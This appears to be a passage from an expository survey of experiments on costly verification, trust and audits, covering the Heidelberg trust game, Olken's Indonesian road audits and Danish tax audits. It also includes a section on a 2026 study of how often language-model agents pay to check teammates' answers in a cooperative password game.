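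Receivers' earnings did not differ significantly between the rounds in which they chose which number to show and those in which senders chose. When senders chose, they almost always showed the higher number, and receivers then asked whether it was high enough. When receivers chose, they checked the lower claim about a third of the time and looked mainly for a mismatch between claim and fact. The earnings result fits the theory by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein on which the experiment was based, in which the receiver can do equally well under either arrangement. It is also consistent with Gao's example of a seller who helps a buyer by naming the feature to inspect.

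### Trusting without checking

A receiver who can't afford to check might stop dealing with the sender altogether. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) expected less trust when checking was expensive. In their experiment at the University of Heidelberg, 152 people played in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. If the investor refused to invest, both players got 15 tokens. If the investor invested, the partner could share the proceeds, leaving the investor with 30 and the partner with 25, or keep most of them, leaving the investor with 5 and the partner with 50.

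Some investors learned automatically what their partner had done. Others had to ask, which was either free or cost 5 tokens, a third of what they gained from a successful investment. Partners never knew whether the investor had checked.

| How the investor learned the outcome | Pairs | Rounds with an investment | Investments checked | Average joint payoff per round, after checking costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
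| Automatically | 18 | 64% | 100% | 46.0 |
| Free on request | 28 | 69% | 100% | 47.3 |
| For 5 tokens | 30 | 71% | 47% | 46.0 |

Charging for checks cut checking by more than half but did not reduce investment. The experiment had so few pairs that it could have missed a modest fall in investment, but a large fall is unlikely because investment was highest in the group that had to pay. Investors in that group spent about 7 percent of their earnings on checks.

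Whether trust stayed the same depends on how it is defined. If trust means willingness to rely on a partner, it did not change. By Elster's definition, in which trusting someone means taking few precautions, trust was higher when checks cost money. But people who stop checking because of the price don't necessarily think better of their partners. Free checks don't show how much investors trusted their partners either, since every investor who could check for free always did.

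Investors who had to pay to check did so mostly at the beginning. After the fifth round, more of them invested without checking than invested and checked, much like Perret and colleagues' trusting strategy.

This fits less well with reputation models that have a known final period, where early checks reveal nothing because strategic senders start out honest. Early checks make more sense if some partners cheat from the start. Where investors learned the outcome automatically, partners kept the money after 17 percent of investments. The share of these investors who invested also fell, as the models predict, from 78 percent in the first round to 22 percent in the last, when a partner had no future investment to lose.

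Partners in the Heidelberg experiment didn't know about the checks, so they couldn't take offense at them. A visible check, however, may reduce the effort it is meant to encourage. In a 2008 experiment by David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval, an employer first chose how closely to monitor an employee, who then chose how hard to work. According to Goeschl and Jarke's summary, closer monitoring increased effort, but resentment or a loss of goodwill seems to have weakened this effect when the same two people interacted repeatedly. Models in which the sender cares only about money leave out this response.

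### Paid checks between AI agents

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust between language models by how much they spent on checking one another. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password, and each knew the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. An agent could pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. An agent that volunteered a wrong password died. If nobody volunteered in a round, one agent died at random, so checking endlessly was also dangerous.

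Three of the agents ran on the model under test. A script controlled the fourth, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. Each model also played without any memory of earlier games, which showed how much it checked teammates it had no information about.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a teammate that was always right | After the teammate was wrong in the first game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
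| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, the four more capable models checked roughly 60 to 85 percent less when they had memory than when they didn't. The two smaller models changed less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance.

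These totals include checks on all teammates, not just the scripted one. A model with memory could also learn that its other teammates were reliable, or that games tended to end well without many checks. The last two columns better test whether the scripted teammate's record mattered, because the models had memory in both cases. A failure in the first game made Gemini 3.1 Pro check much more and Opus and GPT-5.1 somewhat more, but it did not change how often Sonnet checked.

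The models reduced their checking only gradually once the teammate gave correct answers again, and by the end of the 11 games most still checked more than they did with a teammate that had a perfect record. They also resumed checking when a teammate failed after a good start. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus made 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet made 2.9.

The timing of failures also affected whom Sonnet checked. After two failures in a row at the start, it directed 57 percent of its checks at the scripted teammate, compared with 24 percent when the two failures were several games apart. The total number of checks barely changed. A simple count of past failures, like the score in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model of online sellers, would be the same in both cases.

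More checking did not make agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most, and 99 percent of its agents' deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered a password. This result depends on the game's rules, which penalize delay. Chen ran only 5 sequences of games per model with the reliable teammate and 10 with each pattern of failures, and all the puzzles were simple arithmetic. The scripted teammate had no reason to deceive anyone, so the experiment shows how models respond to a record of errors, not to a strategic sender building a reputation.

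### Audits outside the laboratory

In field experiments, researchers usually fix the audit rate and observe how people respond. These experiments can show whether the threat of a check reduces lying, but not whether inspectors would then check less often, so they don't test Tsebelis's claim.

Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied how often an employer audited call-center employees' sales figures. According to Goeschl and Jarke, the most common response was to cheat more when audits became less likely, as strategic senders would. But a significant share of employees didn't become less honest. A mixture of strategic and committed honest senders would produce this pattern, although some employees may not have noticed the change.

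Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) comes closer to the models of audits promised in advance. Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but before construction began, officials told a randomly selected group that an audit was certain. Olken then compared each road's reported cost with an estimate by independent engineers. The Gujarat trial also used independent engineers for its benchmark.

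The promise of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, but most of it remained. In the models, nobody steals if an audit is certain, always exposes theft, and leads to a penalty larger than the gain. The remaining missing spending suggests that audits overlooked some theft or that the consequences were too mild, as in the earlier example where lying was worthwhile even under constant inspection. Some of it may reflect waste or errors in the engineers' estimates. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

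An audit of one firm can also influence others. In a 2005 study, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that after a US state fined one paper mill for water pollution, other mills in the state committed fewer violations too. Higashida cites the study as evidence that a regulator's reputation affects compliance. The finding also supports Dilmé and Garrett's argument that potential offenders learn from a conviction that someone is still inspecting. The fines weren't assigned at random, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment's.

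The strongest evidence on tax returns comes from Denmark, where Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax authority on an experiment involving more than 40,000 people (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011). The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both an earlier audit and a threatening letter led people to declare more of this self-reported income, but neither affected how much they declared of the income that employers or banks had reported.

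When an employer has reported a salary, a computer can compare it with the employee's own report at almost no cost and catch nearly every false one. This is close to Townsend's case of a free and perfect check, where no one gains by lying. The same person may report a salary truthfully and hide cash from a second job, so the result doesn't show that salaried people are more honest by nature. Access to tax records would likewise give a student-loan lender a cheap check on most borrowers' wages, but would help much less with income that only the borrower had reported.
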